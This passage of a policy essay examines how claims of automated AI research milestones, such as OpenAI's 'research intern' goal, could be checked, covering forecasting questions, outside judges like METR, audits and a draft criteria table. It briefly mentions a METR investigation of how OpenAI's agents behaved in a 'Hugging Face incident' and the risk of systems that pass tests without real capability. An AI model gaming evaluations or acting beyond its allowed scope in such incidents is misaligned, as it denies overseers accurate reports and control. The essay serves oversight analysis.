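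OpenAI had many kinds of figures to choose from, some of which were bound to look good, and it published a definition only when it already knew the results. Even people trying to be fair would find it hard in that position not to favour a threshold they had passed, so the complaint doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest.

Both of the answers OpenAI gave that week also suited the company. Announcing a research intern showed investors that it was on schedule. Finding that GPT-6 Astra was below the High level for self-improvement meant the model did not trigger the safeguards OpenAI's policy sets for that level. Both may well be right, but outsiders have to take them on trust.

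Other people act on these answers. Tunguz, an investor, thinks investors heard that productivity had tripled, whereas a chief financial officer would see a company paying for a second and third shift. OpenAI says it published its figures so that the public can have an informed debate about how to govern AI. If the company has misjudged its progress, that debate will be based on wrong information.

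OpenAI's approach still has considerable merit, because naming a date gave outsiders something to hold the company to. Google DeepMind has not named a date for automated research. If critics attack every loosely worded goal, companies may stop publishing goals.

A fixed test would also have had problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests taken from public sources can leak into a model's training data, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had already maxed out all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If OpenAI had chosen a test in October 2025, it might have ended up with a system that passed the test but was little use to its researchers.

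Some of the evidence is also sensitive, because a full record of what the agents did would show competitors which ideas OpenAI is pursuing. And OpenAI did publish figures that it could have left out for a better headline, such as the share of long tasks on which people had to step in.

These are good reasons to announce dated goals and let the company take the first measurements, but weaker reasons for having nobody else check the result. METR spent 11 weeks studying confidential data at Anthropic, so secrecy makes an outside check harder but not impossible. A company can also avoid stale tests by setting the rule for choosing tasks in advance and choosing the tasks later. The unflattering figures make OpenAI's evidence more believable, but OpenAI alone decided that the evidence was good enough.

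Edwards suggests ignoring the announcements and watching whether better models arrive faster than they used to. Anyone can do this, but release dates can't show whether AI did the research. The pace can pick up for other reasons, as it may have with Google DeepMind's autumn releases, and a company can hold back a better model over safety concerns.

### Questions and definitions from outside the companies

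Forecasters have tried to define these milestones precisely, but whether one counts as met can depend on a single word. After OpenAI's announcement, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the intern milestone, as worded in its forecasting question, had been met. The question required an "autonomous" system, whereas OpenAI had described one that works under human direction. If the question had used OpenAI's definition, the announcement would have made a yes almost certain.

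Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a looser question called *AI for AI 1*, and the person who wrote it decides the answer. It concerns AI that can do "intern-level" machine-learning engineering. The writer lists some tasks, such as turning a research paper into a rough working program, but says the answer will be somewhat subjective. The basic idea is a model that the writer could use instead of hiring an intern. Traders put the chance at 75% by the start of 2026 and 78% by the start of 2027, with 14% on later than 2028 or never. The small rise between those dates suggests that some traders were more unsure about what the writer would accept than about when AI would reach that level.

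Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed &gt;$1M training run* has much more careful criteria. It resolves yes only if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind states by the end of 2027 that an AI agent started and managed a training run by itself. The agent has to choose at least one important setting, such as the learning rate, and must be able to change settings without a person reviewing each change. A person may approve the project at the outset, but the run doesn't count if the agent pauses it and needs permission to resume.

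These rules define "autonomous" in a way that people could check against a log. But the question has a serious flaw, because its title and summary set the cost at more than $1 million while its detailed criteria require more than $10 million. If an agent managed a $5 million run, traders on both sides could cite wording that supports them.

The answer also depends on what a company chooses to publish. If an agent manages a suitable run and nobody announces it, the question resolves as no. Several other questions have the same weakness:

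- Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, which is based on a Metaculus question, resolves according to OpenAI's own reports.
- FutureSearch gives a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its research thresholds before the end of 2027. It notes that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds as not reached.
- Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&amp;A score by Dec 31, 2026?* concerns a test of AI research ability, and resolves as ambiguous if there are no published results from 2026. The test was not among the five that OpenAI used in September to judge Astra's capacity for self-improvement.

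Moving a question to an outside website therefore achieves little if the company still supplies the answer. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* has a better arrangement. The person who wrote it has bet $1,000 on no against Geby Jaff, founder of the company Archivara, so neither would be a fair judge. They agreed in advance on three judges, who will review the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026 and assess whether each was produced by giving an AI agent a single high-level goal and having it do the rest. Traders put the chance of yes at 11%.

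Two people with $1,000 at stake thus arranged for a more independent verdict than OpenAI did. But the judges may have to rely on authors' own accounts of how much they helped, and some of the most important AI research never appears in a paper.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, wrote more exact definitions to accompany its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. To have a "superhuman coder," a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The agents must also finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A "superhuman AI researcher" would have to do all the mental work of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run.

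These definitions specify how many copies there must be and how much they may cost, which the term "automated researcher" does not. They also set a far higher standard than OpenAI's 2028 goal. A system that worked at the speed of an average researcher could meet OpenAI's goal and still be far from superhuman.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far a company has automated its AI research. For example, a company could track how its researchers divide their time between running experiments and reviewing AI's work, or keep a list of the actions that AI may take without a person's approval. It could also report how much of its research spending goes to computing power rather than staff.

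Each measure can mislead when used alone. For example, the number of researchers might not warn of automation, because a company might keep hiring until just before AI could replace its staff if people become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together. They also suggest that companies report the most sensitive ones to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals.

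A measure still needs a threshold to show whether a company has reached a milestone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises the 14 measures for lacking a clear point at which automation is excessive. It adds that the companies publishing such figures have not said what values would lead them to impose limits.

### Who could judge

OpenAI once agreed to an outside judge for AGI, a much bigger milestone. Microsoft, a major investor, had contractual rights to OpenAI's technology that would change once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how they tried. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. According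 to a 2024 news report that Willison cites, the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits.

In October 2025, the month OpenAI announced the research intern goal, the two companies changed the process. OpenAI said an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI it made, which meant, as TechRadar noted, that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone.

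The panel seems to have lost its purpose within six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed. But under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. That is the most natural reading, although the announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel.

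Even if the panel had survived, it would have judged only AGI, and only after OpenAI had declared it. The panel existed because Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI declared AGI too early, and so had good reason to want a second opinion. No business partner would lose anything comparable if OpenAI announced a research intern too early.

Reuters reported on 3 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as part of a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor of internal controls might check who can use an unreleased model, but wouldn't need to check whether the model can do a researcher's job.

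State laws come slightly closer. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If auditors check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy, they may have to look at how it decided that a model was below the Critical level for self-improvement. That would be a partial check on automated research, but the first audits could easily come after March 2028.

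OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies, including OpenAI, to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement in public. It also hopes the field will agree on shared ways of measuring that progress. Both steps would make the companies easier to compare, but OpenAI could publish figures every month and still decide for itself when it had an automated researcher. Pachocki goes further and calls for mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But these enforcers would decide whether development is safe enough to continue, not whether a forecast came true.

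None of these arrangements would currently test a research milestone. METR is the closest existing thing to a judge. Besides its work at Anthropic, it has investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident, but it depends on companies for access. METR could probably judge the 2028 milestone if OpenAI gave it that access and somebody had written down what to test.

### Draft criteria for an automated AI researcher

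Making "an automated AI researcher by March 2028" checkable would require answering the six questions that apply to any such milestone. The table gives one possible set of answers.

| Question | Draft answer |
|---|---|
| Which system? | One version of an OpenAI model, with fixed software, that OpenAI's researchers can use. It may run any number of agents, but a project may cost no more than twice what it would cost with human researchers. |
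| Which tasks? | 40 projects, each of which would take a skilled researcher at least 160 working hours. The judges draw them at random from a list of at least 200 that OpenAI's teams want done: 20 on improving models and 20 on alignment. |
| How much human help? | A one-page brief that gives the goal but not the method, and up to two hours per project to answer the system's questions about the goal. People may watch everything and approve or refuse any step. If they correct the system or give it an idea, the project counts as a failure. |
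| What success rate? | 30 of the 40. A project succeeds if its main result holds up when someone repeats the work, and at least two of three judges would accept it from a skilled researcher. A well-supported negative result can succeed. |
| What date? | The system finishes all the work by the end of 31 March 2028, and the judges publish their verdict by 30 June. |
| Who judges? | Three researchers, named by 30 June 2027. OpenAI picks one, METR picks another, and those two pick the third. They see the full records in confidence and publish the totals. If OpenAI refuses access, the milestone counts as not met. |

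The 160 hours are four working weeks, about seven times as long as a three-day intern task. OpenAI has spoken only of "larger research projects", so someone could reasonably argue for a longer period. Even so, the standard is well beyond what agents could do in late 2026. By the rough estimate based on the October figures in EconoTimes, agents had an 18% chance of completing a three-day task alone and would have had only about a 6% chance on a 160-hour task. The standard is 75%, so meeting it would show substantial progress.

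Drawing the projects at random would stop OpenAI from choosing only those that suit its system. The test would also stay current, because the list would consist of problems that researchers care about in late 2027, many of which nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's teams would want the projects done anyway, so the test would waste little computing power.

The list also has to consist of work that somebody wants. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers on how much more value they created with AI, because asking how much faster they worked can give a different answer. It gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. This would have taken much longer without AI, but it may not matter much to the project. A system could complete hundreds of such projects and contribute very little.

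With 40 projects, luck has a limited effect on the result. A system with a true success rate of 60% would have about a 4% chance of reaching 30 successes, while one with a true rate of 80% would have an 84% chance. A stricter test would need more projects, and experts would need time to judge each one.

The last rule, on access, stops a company that expects to fail from making the result ambiguous by refusing to give the judges access. The rule may seem harsh, because OpenAI could have an excellent automated researcher and still refuse.

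OpenAI's current wording leaves open whether a project counts as a success if a supervisor has to correct the research. Under the draft, it counts as a failure. Suppose the judges would accept 34 of the 40 projects, and OpenAI's staff watched all of them and approved every large training run. If a researcher also pointed out an unfair comparison in three of the 34, then 31 count and OpenAI meets the milestone. If researchers made such corrections in nine, only 25 count and OpenAI misses it. In both cases OpenAI could truthfully announce an automated researcher that works under human supervision and succeeds 85% of the time, but only the first system could do most of the work without the supervisors' ideas.

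A case is harder to judge when people helped before the project began. Suppose 31 projects succeed without anyone correcting the system. The records show that in four of them, the system searched OpenAI's internal messages, found a promising idea that a researcher had sketched months earlier but never tested, and carried it out. Without those four projects, OpenAI would miss the milestone.

The draft has no rule for this, and a good one is hard to write. Human researchers often read their colleagues' notes, so barring the system from doing so would hold it to a stricter standard than the people it is supposed to match. But if the notes contain the main idea, the system has only done what a very good intern would do. The judges would have to decide how much of each idea was already in the notes, and two careful judges could disagree.
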